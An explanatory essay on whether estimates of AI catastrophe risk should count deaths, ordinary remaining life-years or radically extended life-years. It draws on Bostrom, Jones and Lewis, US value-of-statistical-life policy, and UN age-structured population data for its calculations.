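# Counting the lost life-years of people alive today, including radically extended lives, in estimates of AI risk

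## What an estimate of AI's death toll counts

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could one day kill most or all of humanity, either because someone uses it to make a weapon or because people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Estimates of AI risk combine the probability of such a catastrophe with a measure of what people would lose. That measure can be the number of deaths, or the ordinary years that the dead would otherwise have lived, which come to about 40 each. It can also include the centuries they might have lived if safe AI had led to medicine that ends ageing, which raises the loss per person to 1,000 years or more. The choice of measure matters a great deal even to someone who gives no weight to people not yet born.

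### The basic calculation

Call an event caused by AI that kills everyone alive a catastrophe. The expected loss from it is the product of three numbers:

expected loss = chance of catastrophe × people alive × loss per person

Take a chance of 1%, purely for illustration. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the world's population at 8.2 billion. If the loss per person is one life, the product is 82 million expected deaths. Nobody is predicting that 82 million people will die. In 99 cases out of 100 the catastrophe does not happen, in the remaining case it kills 8.2 billion, and 82 million is the average. (The UN projection for July 2026, which Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reproduces, is 8.30 billion. That would make it 83 million, and nothing turns on the difference.)

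A life-year is one year lived by one person. Multiplying deaths by remaining life expectancy, the average number of further years that people of a given age will live, gives the life-years lost. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gets a worldwide figure of 40 years by subtracting a median age of a little over 30 from a life expectancy at birth of roughly 73, then rounding. At 40 years each, 82 million deaths amount to a loss of about 3.3 billion expected life-years.

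The largest count assumes radical life extension, meaning medicine that stops or reverses ageing so that people live for centuries. People would still die of accidents, violence and some illnesses, so the count depends on their mortality rate, the chance of dying in a given year. If that rate stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by it. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a rate of about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of a little over 1,400 years. Bostrom therefore uses 1,400 years as the extended lifespan, meaning the remaining life expectancy of a person who receives radical life extension. At 1,400 years each, the same 82 million deaths amount to about 115 billion expected life-years lost.

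| Unit | Loss per person | Loss if the catastrophe happens | Expected loss at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 life | 8.2 billion | 82 million |
| Ordinary life-years | 40 years | 328 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Extended life-years | 1,400 years | 11.5 trillion | 115 billion |

Whether an estimate counts ordinary or extended life-years can matter more than the probability of the risk, which arguments about AI risk tend to focus on. Going from 1% to 10% multiplies each row of the table by ten, while going from ordinary to extended life-years multiplies the loss by 35. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and counts extended lives therefore arrives at 115 billion expected life-years, compared with 33 billion for someone who puts it at 10% and counts ordinary lives. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers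 whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's whole long-term potential, so the term also covers some outcomes that leave people alive.

Health economists usually weight each year of life by the person's health or quality of life, and measure the total in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year at a weight of 0.5 counts as half. The weighting changes little for ordinary lifespans. World Health Organization estimates put life expectancy at 73.3 years in 2023 and healthy life expectancy at 62.8 (Global Issues, *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says*, 2026), so about six sevenths of an average life is spent in good health. Gregory Lewis notes in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018) that halving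 the total would require everyone who went on living to do so at a weight of 0.5, which is in the range for major depression or blindness. The weights for extended lives are guesses, because nobody has lived one yet.

### Why leave out future generations

Much of the writing on human extinction is based on a different loss, that of the people who might one day have lived. The number of these people is also the usual argument for longtermism, the view that how good our acts are depends mainly on their effects on the far future. The EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk*, an encyclopedia entry from the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), gives a figure of around 10<sup>35</sup> biological human beings whom the universe could sustain. If the loss is counted that way, 8.2 billion deaths are a tiny fraction of it.

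The same entry quotes a well-known case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. If only people alive today count, the view he attributed to most people is right, because the first war would kill 8.1 billion of today's population and killing everyone would add another 82 million deaths.

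This way of counting rests on the person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, explain how the view narrows the population that matters. Our acts affect who will exist, so each thing we might do leads to a different set of future people. Suppose also that existing cannot be better or worse for a person than never existing, which some philosophers deny. Then nothing we do makes people in the distant future better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. We can then benefit only people who already exist, and perhaps a few who will exist very soon.

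Versions of the view differ over which people count. A wide version counts everyone who will exist whatever we choose. As Lewis remarks, planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer then harms the people it will kill. On a narrow version, which counts only people who exist now, the bomb harms no one unless some of them are still alive in a thousand years. Estimates of the loss to existing people use the narrow version, so the later a catastrophe happens, the smaller the estimate. By 2060, many people alive today will have died of other causes, and people born since will not count.

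People who reject the person-affecting view may still want an estimate that conforms to it. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley give two reasons why a democratic government cannot simply adopt the longtermist argument. Many citizens reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, and following it would require governments to impose extreme burdens on people now for minuscule reductions in risk. An argument based on the interests of people alive today avoids both problems, and Shulman and Thornley think it is strong enough to justify government spending on preventing catastrophes. Starting from published estimates, they put the average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in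 a car accident.

Jones expresses the same idea in dollars. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the total a population would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. American agencies set it at around $10 million. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per capita. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. It also leaves out extended lifespans, since Jones has in mind people with about 40 years left.

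Another, plainer motive is persuasion. Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, complained that advocates were asking newcomers to care about descendants in the year 30,000 when they could have said that AI might kill "you and everyone you know". Arguments for reducing AI risk that do not rest on the value of future generations are usually called near-termist. But according to *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* (2022), the forecaster Eli Lifland holds that reducing existential risk is not much more effective than the alternatives if one ignores future generations. As the EA Forum entry points out, a moral view may hold that preventing extinction is good without holding that it should come before other good things, and a large number of life-years can establish only the first claim.

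### How extended lives entered the estimates

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) had already raised the idea that life extension changes the calculation. Bostrom wrote mainly for total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, no matter who has it. For them, Bostrom argued, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years in colonising space. The final section considers the person-affecting view, on which extinction cuts an average of perhaps 40 years from each of some six billion lives if nobody alive today will live to benefit from that colonisation. Bostrom judged this a large disaster, but "in the same big ballpark as other ongoing human tragedies" such as poverty and disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not override every other goal.

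Bostrom then included life extension. Given how badly people forecast technology, it seemed unwarranted to him to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs within current lifetimes below about 1%. He had in mind far more than 1,400 years of life, perhaps billions of years of subjective experience, and the argument depends mainly on that length. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, far more than the ordinary 40, whereas a 1% chance of living 1,400 years instead of 40 adds fewer than 14. A total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, but the argument also implies, as readers in 2003 could easily overlook, that someone who cares about existing people has to balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age while they wait.

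Lewis's 2018 person-affecting estimate, apparently the first, counted only ordinary remaining years of life and mentioned extended lives in one clause of its closing caveats. In *Person-affecting views may be dominated* (2019), Carl Shulman used Bostrom's earlier argument against the philosopher Michael Plant, who had appealed to a person-affecting view to support short-run help for creatures that already exist. Shulman replied that a significant chance of radical life extension makes the long term orders of magnitude more important, even if only those creatures matter.

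In 2022 the philosopher William MacAskill, in a reply to Alexander's post, warned against trying to persuade people who are not longtermists to worry about AI risk. He said they might notice how much they could gain if AI went well, decide that the danger was small by comparison, and want AI built faster.

Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does something close to this, though without assuming that the danger is small. It bases a model of when to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) on the comparison between 40 years and 1,400, and for many settings the best choice in the model is to move quickly. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström called the exclusive focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism. Bostrom acknowledges the restriction in a note at the top of the forum version,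 where he warns that the paper leaves out other important factors that bear on the best timeline all things considered.

### The choices behind the number

A 1% risk can be expressed as 82 million deaths, 3.3 billion life-years or 115 billion life-years, and arithmetic alone can't settle which figure to use. The first choice is whether to count deaths or life-years. Counting deaths treats the death of a child and that of a ninety-year-old as equal losses, whereas counting life-years gives more weight to the child's. People who are sure that every life matters equally may still disagree about which count respects that principle.

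Any count of lost years also needs a baseline, which is how much longer people are assumed to have lived without the catastrophe. The 115 billion figure is based on the assumption that everyone alive would have received radical life extension. That may be right if the alternative to catastrophe is safe and powerful AI that quickly transforms medicine. If the alternative is that nobody builds such AI, a baseline of about 40 more years is more natural, and the same deaths count as far fewer lost years.

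Even if the baseline is 1,400 years, death may not be 35 times as bad for a person as it would be with 40 years left. That depends on prudential value, which is how good something is for the person concerned rather than overall. On the deprivationist account, death is bad because of the good life it takes away, so a longer loss is worse. *Life Extension and the Badness of Death* (Mosakas, 2025) is about how this account applies to longer lives. People who reject the account may discount the whole estimate, as Lewis concedes. Even a deprivationist can doubt that every further century is worth as much as the one before. Bostrom observes that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left.

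The estimate also depends on the discount rate, which is the percentage by which a year of life counts for less with each year it lies in the future. At 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. The choice of rate makes a moderate difference when lifespans are ordinary, but it can remove nearly all the gain from extended lifespans.

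Gustafsson and Kosonen define the far future as starting 100 years from now, so about 1,300 of the 1,400 years fall within it, even though people already alive would live all of them. They use the term "prudential longtermism" for the view that how well our acts serve a living person can depend mainly on far-future effects. An argument based on those years doesn't count future generations, so it is near-termist in the usual sense. But it still depends on what medicine, society and the risk of death will be like many centuries from now, and some people turned to near-termist arguments to avoid depending on such things.

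## Counting deaths or counting life-years

Suppose a newborn, a 40-year-old and an 80-year-old die. Someone who counts deaths records three equal losses, on the principle that nobody's life is worth more than anyone else's. Someone who counts life-years thinks a death is worse the more years of life it takes. According to American figures in Kniesner and Viscusi's *A Tale of the Tails* (2024), a study of how regulators value deaths in youth and old age, the newborn could expect to live about 76 more years, the 40-year-old 39 and the 80-year-old a little under 9. By that measure, the newborn's death is about twice as bad as the 40-year-old's and more than eight times as bad as the 80-year-old's.

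Both principles are hard to accept in extreme cases. Doctors and safety rules can only postpone deaths. If a drug gives a dying patient one more month, someone who counts only deaths must either ignore the month or treat it as equal to a child's whole future. Kniesner and Viscusi generally want regulators to value all deaths equally, but for drugs like this one they too would count the time gained. A strict count of life-years implies that we should save one newborn rather than eight 80-year-olds. It also implies that we should save the newborn rather than a 20-year-old with 58 years left. Even people who favour the young may hesitate over this, because a 20-year-old's death also destroys an education, friendships and the results of two decades of parental effort.

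Another argument for favouring the young concerns the years people have already had. According to the "fair innings" argument, which Kniesner and Viscusi explain in terms of baseball, older people have had their turn at bat. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some people used it to argue that hospitals short of ventilators should keep them for younger patients. It usually favours the same people as a count of life-years, because people who have lived a long time tend to have little time left. But if a 30-year-old and a 75-year-old both have ten years to live, the fair innings argument favours the 30-year-old even though both stand to lose the same number of life-years.

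Radical life extension would make the conclusions of the two arguments differ much more. A 75-year-old with another 1,400 years ahead would lose as many life-years by dying as a 30-year-old with the same prospects, but would already have had what we now regard as a full life. So people who count life-years only because they think everyone deserves a fair innings have no obvious reason to count the extra centuries. They could reply that a fair innings gets longer once other people can live for centuries, but they would have to argue for that separately.

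### When the choice changes a ranking

If AI catastrophes would kill everyone alive, their risks rank the same whether we count deaths or life-years. Switching to life-years multiplies each risk by the same average of about 40 years per death, as long as the catastrophes would happen at about the same time. No one loses out to a younger person either, since nobody survives.

The choice of unit matters when we compare AI risk with causes that mostly kill the very young or the very old. Suppose, using invented costs, that it takes $4,000 to prevent the death of one 80-year-old, $5,000 of AI safety spending to prevent one expected death, and $6,000 to prevent the death of one baby. Per death, the programme for the elderly is the best buy and the programme for infants the worst. If the 80-year-old would lose 9 years, the average victim of an AI catastrophe 40 and the baby 73, then saving a life-year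 costs $444 in the programme for the elderly, $125 in AI safety and $82 in infant health, so the order reverses.

Switching from deaths to ordinary life-years makes infant health look about 1.8 times better relative to AI safety, and care for 80-year-olds about 4.4 times worse. The switch can therefore reverse a ranking only if the costs per death differ by less than these factors. Both factors are smaller than the gap between the 1% risk that Jones assumes and the medians of 5% and 10% in the survey of AI researchers, which are five and ten times as high.

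Among more familiar causes of death, Kniesner and Viscusi expect that car crashes, drownings, fires and measles would keep their priority if regulators counted life-years instead of deaths, because the victims lose so many years. Heart disease, strokes, cancer and falls among the elderly would drop in priority. An average cancer death takes less than 40% as many years as an average death in a car crash. Environmental rules would be hurt most, because their cost per life saved would more than double, and in some cases triple, after adjusting for the years lost relative to a car crash death.

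### The price of a death and the price of a year

Governments weigh the benefits of safety measures against their costs in money, so they need a price for whichever unit they count, deaths or life-years. The price for deaths is called the value of a statistical life, and it is based on what people will pay to avoid a small risk of dying, not a certain death. In an example the U.S. Coast Guard gives its economists, people will each pay $132 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. If 100,000 people do so, they pay $13.2 million in total and prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $13.2 million.

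Economists infer these values mostly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, and sometimes from surveys. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bases its figure on 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991. They range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million in 2022 dollars, with a mean of $10.7 million (EPA 2024).

In wage data, the value of a statistical life rises until middle age and then falls, whereas it would fall steadily with age if people paid for safety in proportion to the years they had left. Kniesner and Viscusi report $6.1 million for American workers aged 18, a peak of $14.3 million at 46, and $9.4 million at 62. Earnings follow a similar curve, so young workers may pay the least for safety because they have less money, even though they have the most years to lose. This is a reason not to treat willingness to pay as a direct measure of how bad a death is.

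The price of a life-year comes from the price of a death. The simplest method is to divide by remaining life expectancy, so that $10 million for someone with 40 years left becomes $250,000 a year. Kniesner and Viscusi prefer a formula that discounts later years:

value of a life-year = r × VSL ÷ (1 − (1 + r)<sup>−L</sup>)

Here VSL is the value of a statistical life, r is the discount rate and L is the number of years left. At a discount rate of 3%, the same $10 million is about $433,000 a year. This is higher than the undiscounted figure because later years count for less and the total must still be $10 million.

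In 2023 the EPA used the simple method to estimate the harm from greenhouse gases, whose victims are disproportionately over 65. In Kniesner and Viscusi's reconstruction, the calculation starts from $12.6 million for a 40-year-old, or $326,000 for each remaining year. The table compares the results with those from valuing every death at $12.6 million.

| Age at death | Years lost | Value per year if all deaths count equally | Value of the death if all years count equally |
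|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 76 | $166,000 | $24.8 million |
| 40 | 39 | $326,000 | $12.6 million |
| 80 | 9 | about $1.5 million | $2.8 million |

The last column depends on the assumption that a year is worth the same at any age. Wage data don't support this either. With discounting, the average value of a life-year among American workers is $516,000, but it reaches $686,000 at age 54.

### The "senior discount" of 2003

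A much milder adjustment for age caused a political row in the United States. The Bush administration was promoting Clear Skies, an initiative to reduce air pollution, and about three quarters of the deaths the EPA expected it to prevent were among people over 65. Reason's *Cost of Living* (2003) reported that, in one analysis, the agency valued the death of a person over 70 at $2.3 million and that of a younger person at $3.7 million. The EPA took the reduction from a British survey, which Kniesner and Viscusi think was a poor basis for an American policy because incomes in Britain are lower and some of the survey's estimates were not statistically significant.

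Opponents called the adjustment the "senior death discount" and objected that the government was treating old people as worth less than everyone else. Some protesters at a public hearing in Los Angeles wore stickers that read "Senior Discount, 37% Off", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*. *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors*, a statement on the website of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, also complained that the lower value made rules against pollution look less beneficial than they were.

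John Graham, who oversaw regulation at the White House, replied that drug regulators routinely counted life-years. He also pointed out that recent rules had valued each year at $273,000 for older people and only $172,000 for those under 65. This did not persuade the protesters, and in May 2003 the head of the EPA, Christie Whitman, promised that the agency "will not, I repeat, not, use age-adjusted analysis in decision making". A strict count of life-years would have gone much further than the policy she abandoned. In the table above, it reduces the value of preventing an 80-year-old's death by 78%.

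In *Lives, Life-Years, and Willingness to Pay* (2004), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the government should count life-years, because a programme that saves young people produces more welfare than one that saves old people. Sunstein also argued that valuing every death equally could itself be called discrimination against the young, because it values each year of an old person's life far more than each year of a young person's ($1.5 million compared with $166,000 in the table). He added that age is unlike race or sex, since every old person was once young and most young people will eventually be old.

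That last point works best for a rule that stays in force for decades, so that the same people benefit from it in youth and lose by it in old age. People who are already 75 when the rule comes in only lose by it. The argument about the price of a year doesn't have this weakness, but an opponent can say that an old person's few remaining years should count for more because they are all that person has. Sunstein's view that willingness to pay is generally the place to begin when pricing a year raises a different problem, because in the later wage data 18-year-olds, whom a count of life-years should favour, pay less for safety than anyone else.

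### What governments do now

American regulators still mostly give every death the same value. In September 2003 the White House issued Circular A-4, its instructions for cost-benefit analysis, which told agencies not to vary the value by age. *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, a Congressional Research Service report, says the circular also recommended that agencies consider reporting life-years alongside. The EPA guidelines now advise against both a standard price per life-year and separate values for different ages, because each requires large assumptions, some of which studies have contradicted. (A year before those guidelines, the EPA's own greenhouse gas estimate had priced life-years.) The Department of Transportation uses a value of $14.2 million per statistical life for 2025, a figure that appears with its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation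 of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The health department tells analysts to test their results with a constant value per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) if a rule mainly affects the very young or the very old (HHS 2021).

In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission told its analysts to double the value of preventing a death for people under 18 when testing how sensitive their results were. In February 2026 it went back to one value for all ages. It gave several reasons in its Federal Register notice (2026), including that the evidence came from only four survey studies, some of them of parents in places such as Milan and Orlando, and that the value of preventing a person's death would have halved on their 18th birthday.

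Other governments have been more willing to adjust for age. Resources' *Mortality Risk Valuation and Age* reports that Canada adopted a value 25% lower for people over 65 in 2000, and that the European Commission first recommended a value that declined with age and later moved to life-years. Practice also varies by field. According to a report quoted in the blog post *Valuing "Lives Saved" vs. "Life-Years Saved"* (2008), analysts of environmental and transport policy have often counted lives, while those in medicine, vaccination and disease screening have preferred life-years. A comparison of AI risk with road safety should therefore count deaths, and a comparison with vaccination should count life-years.

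The American dispute over whether to count deaths or life-years began with air pollution, but for now the question doesn't arise there. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, because it considered the estimates too uncertain. Lisa Robinson objects in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* that leaving out an uncertain benefit gives the false impression that it is zero. The same objection applies to leaving AI risk out of a cost-benefit analysis on the grounds that nobody can measure it precisely.

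### How much to spend on AI risk

Jones uses both deaths and life-years to estimate what the United States should spend to reduce AI risk. Jones starts with the usual $10 million per death, for an average American with about 40 years left. In the model, any catastrophe happens ten years from now, when the same person will have only 30 years left. Jones therefore cuts the value in proportion, to $7.5 million, which in effect counts life-years.

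Jones then converts the money into years of consumption, which the model treats as equal to GDP. Americans each consume about $56,000 a year, so the $7.5 million, discounted by about 1% a year, is worth roughly 120 years of consumption today. Avoiding a 1% risk of losing that much is worth 1.2 years of consumption. Jones assumes that only half of the risk can be removed, however much people spend, which lowers the value to 0.6 years.

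Whether any spending is worthwhile also depends on how well it works. Jones supposes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. To a close approximation, it then makes sense to spend something if

share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove × years until the catastrophe × willingness to pay > 1

With Jones's numbers, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. The best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk were 0.1%, the left side would be 0.3 and the best amount would be zero.

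Nobody knows most of these inputs, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk varied from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in 65% of the runs, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP across all runs. In 33% of the runs the best amount was zero, mainly because a low risk coincided with ineffective spending. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so 65% is not the probability that spending at least 1% of GDP is right. When Jones raised the maximum risk to 10%, nearer to what many AI researchers expect, the share of runs where the best amount was zero fell to 13%.

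The choice between deaths and life-years has little effect on this result. If Jones had followed American practice and kept the value at $10 million for people who are ten years older, the best amount would have been between 15.8% and 20.2% of GDP (the second figure is the model's result for a life worth $15 million today). A more serious doubt is whether the price people pay to avoid small risks also applies to a large one. A 1% risk is a thousand times greater than the Coast Guard's 1 in 100,000, so at the same rate a person would pay $132,000 to avoid it instead of $132, and few people have that much. Jones's model partly allows for this, because each further dollar people give up hurts them more than the last.

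The unit matters more in Jones's comparison with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to the disease, which killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Jones suggests that a similar effort against AI risk could be worthwhile, but admits that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. A 0.3% chance that AI kills everyone means as many expected deaths as a pandemic that kills 0.3% of the population. But Covid-19 killed mostly old people, and an American aged 75 has only 11.6 years left on average. If that was the typical loss, the same chance of an AI catastrophe would mean losing more than three times as many expected life-years, so the comparison understates the case for spending on AI risk.

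Jones included longer lifespans in a 2024 paper on how much risk to accept for AI's benefits. In this model, only the highest value of a life used in the random runs, $15 million, allows for somewhat longer lives. Whether that is enough for radical life extension depends on how we price the extra years. At $250,000 a year, a life of 1,400 years would be worth $350 million. At the discounted price of $433,000 a year and a 3% discount rate, the same 1,400 years are worth only $14.4 million.

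## Turning eight billion deaths into remaining life-years

The average of 40 lost years per person is a shortcut that Bostrom rounded for simplicity. An exact count has to start from people's ages, because a catastrophe would take 74 years from a two-year-old and about eight and a half from an 80-year-old. For each age, we multiply the number of people by the years they have left, then add up the results:

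life-years lost = sum over all ages of (people of that age × their remaining life expectancy)

The population figures and life expectancies used here both come from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, which the UN expects to revise in July 2027. Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* lists the projected population for July 2026 in five-year age groups. GeoRank, a statistics website, publishes the world life table for the same year. A life table gives the chance of dying at each age, which demographers use to calculate how much longer people of any age can expect to live. For example, there are 629 million people aged 20 to 24, and someone in the middle of that group can expect to live another 55 years. If they all died, they would lose 34.6 billion life-years in total. The table below gives the results of this calculation for all age groups, merged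 into five broader ones.

| Age | People | Average years left | Life-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 2.00 billion | 68.9 | 138 billion |
| 15–29 | 1.90 billion | 55.1 | 105 billion |
| 30–44 | 1.75 billion | 41.3 | 72 billion |
| 45–64 | 1.77 billion | 26.3 | 46 billion |
| 65 and over | 0.88 billion | 12.1 | 11 billion |
| Everyone | 8.30 billion | 44.8 | 372 billion |

The world's population has 372 billion life-years remaining, or 44.8 per person. A 1% chance of catastrophe therefore has an expected loss of 3.7 billion life-years, compared with 3.3 billion if each person had 40 years left. Children under 15 make up 24% of the population but would account for 37% of the years lost, while people aged 65 and over make up nearly 11% and would account for less than 3%.

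Demographers already use this average for other purposes. The Austrian Academy of Sciences calls it the "population average remaining years of life" and treats it as a complement to average age. Goerlich Gisbert (2011) proposed a similar weighted average to measure a society's "life potential", which rises when death rates fall and drops when the population ages.

### Why subtraction gives too few years

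The usual shortcut is to subtract people's average age from life expectancy at birth. In 2026 life expectancy at birth is 73.8 years and the average age, calculated from the same population figures, is 34.3. That gives 39.5 remaining years per person, which is over five years too few.

Subtracting a person's age from life expectancy at birth underestimates their remaining years, because life expectancy at birth is an average over all newborns, including those who will die young. At 2026 death rates, about 6% of newborns die before they turn 30, at an average age of about nine. The other 94% live to 78 on average, so the overall average is 73.8. People who are 30 today have already survived childhood and can expect 48 more years, while subtraction gives 43.8. Even a one-year-old can expect more remaining years than a newborn (74.7 compared with 73.8), because the risk of dying is higher in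 the first year of life than in any other year until about age 71.

The error gets worse with age. IIASA's *Aging Demographic Data Sheet 2020* puts men's life expectancy at birth at 69.9 years worldwide. Subtracting his age from that figure gives a 65-year-old man less than five more years, but men of that age could expect 15.6. For people older than the life expectancy at birth, the shortcut gives a negative number. It would work if we replaced life expectancy at birth with the average age that people alive today can expect to reach, which is a little over 79, but finding that average requires going through the ages one by one anyway.

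Lewis subtracted an average age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5, which left 32.5 years each, or 247 billion for the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018. This average is 12 years too low. Only about five of those years come from the subtraction method, and the rest come from the inputs. An average age of 38 is too high even for today's population, which is older than it was in 2018, and the UN now puts life expectancy in 2018 at 72.4.

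Bostrom's figure is closer, partly by luck. He subtracted the median age, which is about three years lower than the mean because the world has more young people than old. This cancels more than half of the error. With 2026 figures his method gives 42.7 years, but rounding that to 40 undoes most of the correction. These differences matter little for the comparison with extended lifespans, since 1,400 years is 31 times 44.8 instead of 35 times 40. They matter more for estimates that count only ordinary years, such as Lewis's.

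### What the life table assumes

GeoRank's figures come from a period life table, which applies the death rates of a single year to a whole life. A child who is five now will turn 80 in 2101, but the table assigns that child the 5.9% chance of dying that 80-year-olds face in 2026. A cohort life table uses the death rates that people born in the same year actually face at each age. For people still alive, that means forecasting death rates for the rest of their lives.

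Period tables can mislead badly in an unusual year. World life expectancy fell from 51.6 years in 1958 to 47.8 in 1960 because of China's Great Famine. The 1960 figure is the average lifespan of imaginary people who face that year's death rates all their lives, and no real newborn had such a future. Life expectancy fell less during Covid-19, from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 in 2021, and was back at 72.6 by 2022.

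In most years the table underestimates remaining life instead, because death rates have been falling. Life expectancy rose by more than seven years between 2000 and 2026. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths in the late 2050s to occur at 80 or older, compared with 17% in 1995, partly because populations are growing older. If death rates keep falling, people alive today will live longer on average than the 2026 table implies, and 372 billion life-years is too low. Each year added to the average adds 8.3 billion life-years to the total. How many years to add depends on what we think medicine would have achieved without the catastrophe.

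In *A new perspective on population aging*, Sanderson and Scherbov found that the choice between period and cohort life tables usually makes little difference to their measure of age. The measure assigns each person the age at which people in a reference year had the same number of years left. If a 40-year-old in 2050 can expect 50 more years, and 30-year-olds in 2000 could expect the same, the 40-year-old counts as 30. Because the measure compares two life tables, an error that affects both should largely cancel. It would not cancel this way in a total of life-years, which adds up the remaining years directly.

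The calculation also applies the world's average death rates to everyone, which makes the total somewhat too high because children are more likely than old people to live in Africa. Based on the regional figures in *All countries*, a table by France's demographic research institute, INED, about 36% of this year's births are in Africa, where life expectancy is lowest, at 64.4 years. If we weight each region's life expectancy by its births, this year's newborns can expect 71.9 years, not 73.8. The gap is probably smaller for adults, so a country-by-country calculation might lower the average of 44.8 remaining years by about a year. Further falls in death rates could easily outweigh that reduction.

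An adjustment for health takes off more. According to World Health Organization figures that GeoRank cites, a newborn can expect 62.1 years in full health, about 12 fewer than total life expectancy. At 60, people can expect 14 healthy years out of nearly 22, so they still have about eight years of ill health ahead. Most poor health comes late in life, which means that people in their thirties have used up many of their healthy years and few of their unhealthy ones. If the average person loses nine or ten years to poor health, 44.8 years become about 35 healthy ones, and the world total falls to roughly 290 billion. That is a reduction of about a fifth, compared with about a sixth for a whole life on the same figures. (It is only a rough figure, since the two organisations produce their estimates separately.)

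### Catastrophes that kill only some people

AI might also cause a disaster that leaves most people alive, for example by helping someone to make a biological weapon. The formula then needs one more term, the share of people of each age who die:

life-years lost = sum over all ages of (people of that age × share killed × their remaining life expectancy)

If a disaster kills 1% of the world's population, or 83 million people, and people of all ages die at the same rate, the loss is 3.7 billion life-years, the same as the expected loss from a 1% chance that everyone dies. If all 83 million victims are 65 or over, the loss is 1.0 billion life-years, and if they are all under 15, it is 5.7 billion. The deaths of 154 million children would take away as many life-years as the deaths of all 880 million people aged 65 and over.

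Multiplying deaths by 44.8 is therefore reliable only when everyone dies or when age doesn't affect who dies. It can also give too low a total if some people survive but die earlier than they otherwise would have. Suppose a disaster kills 10% of people at random and wrecks enough hospitals and farms to shorten everyone else's life by two years. The deaths remove 37 billion life-years, and the survivors lose another 15 billion, which a count of deaths would leave out.

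### How the total shrinks with time

The estimates so far assume that the catastrophe happens today. On the narrow person-affecting view, a later one would cause a smaller loss, because fewer of the people who count would still be alive and they would have fewer years left. The table below shows how the loss shrinks with delay if death rates stay at their 2026 levels.

| When the catastrophe happens | People alive today who are still living | Average years left | Life-years lost | Share of today's total |
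|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8.3 billion | 44.8 | 372 billion | 100% |
| In 10 years | 7.6 billion | 38.3 | 292 billion | 79% |
| In 20 years | 6.8 billion | 32.4 | 220 billion | 59% |
| In 50 years | 3.6 billion | 17.4 | 63 billion | 17% |

The count falls by 80 billion life-years in the first ten years because people alive today will have lived that many years by then. Even if a catastrophe were certain, postponing it from today until 2036 would give them 80 billion more years of life, over a fifth of what they stood to lose.

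The remaining life-years of people alive today fall faster than the number of survivors. After 50 years, 43% of them are still living, but together they have only 17% of the original life-years left. Counting life-years instead of deaths can therefore change which of two risks to everyone ranks higher, if the risks lie at different dates. Among people alive today, a 3% chance of catastrophe in 50 years means more expected deaths than a 1% chance now (108 million compared with 83 million), but only about half as many expected life-years lost (1.9 billion compared with 3.7 billion).

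The expected loss from a risk quoted "per century" depends on when the catastrophe happens, because people alive today have fewer life-years left to lose as time passes. If they all died now, they would lose about 372 billion life-years. If a 1% risk is spread evenly over the next hundred years, the average loss in a catastrophe is about 106 billion, so the expected loss is 1.1 billion life-years instead of 3.7 billion. The reduction is smaller if the danger from AI is concentrated in the next 20 years, because at least 59% of the 372 billion life-years remain throughout that period.

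The narrow view also makes planning inconsistent over time. According to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026), about 132 million people are born each year. At that rate, 1.3 billion people will be born by 2036. Their deaths count for nothing in an estimate made today, but anyone who holds the same view in 2036 will count them. A government that followed the view would put a low value now on preventing a catastrophe in 2076, and could predict that it would later regret having done so little.

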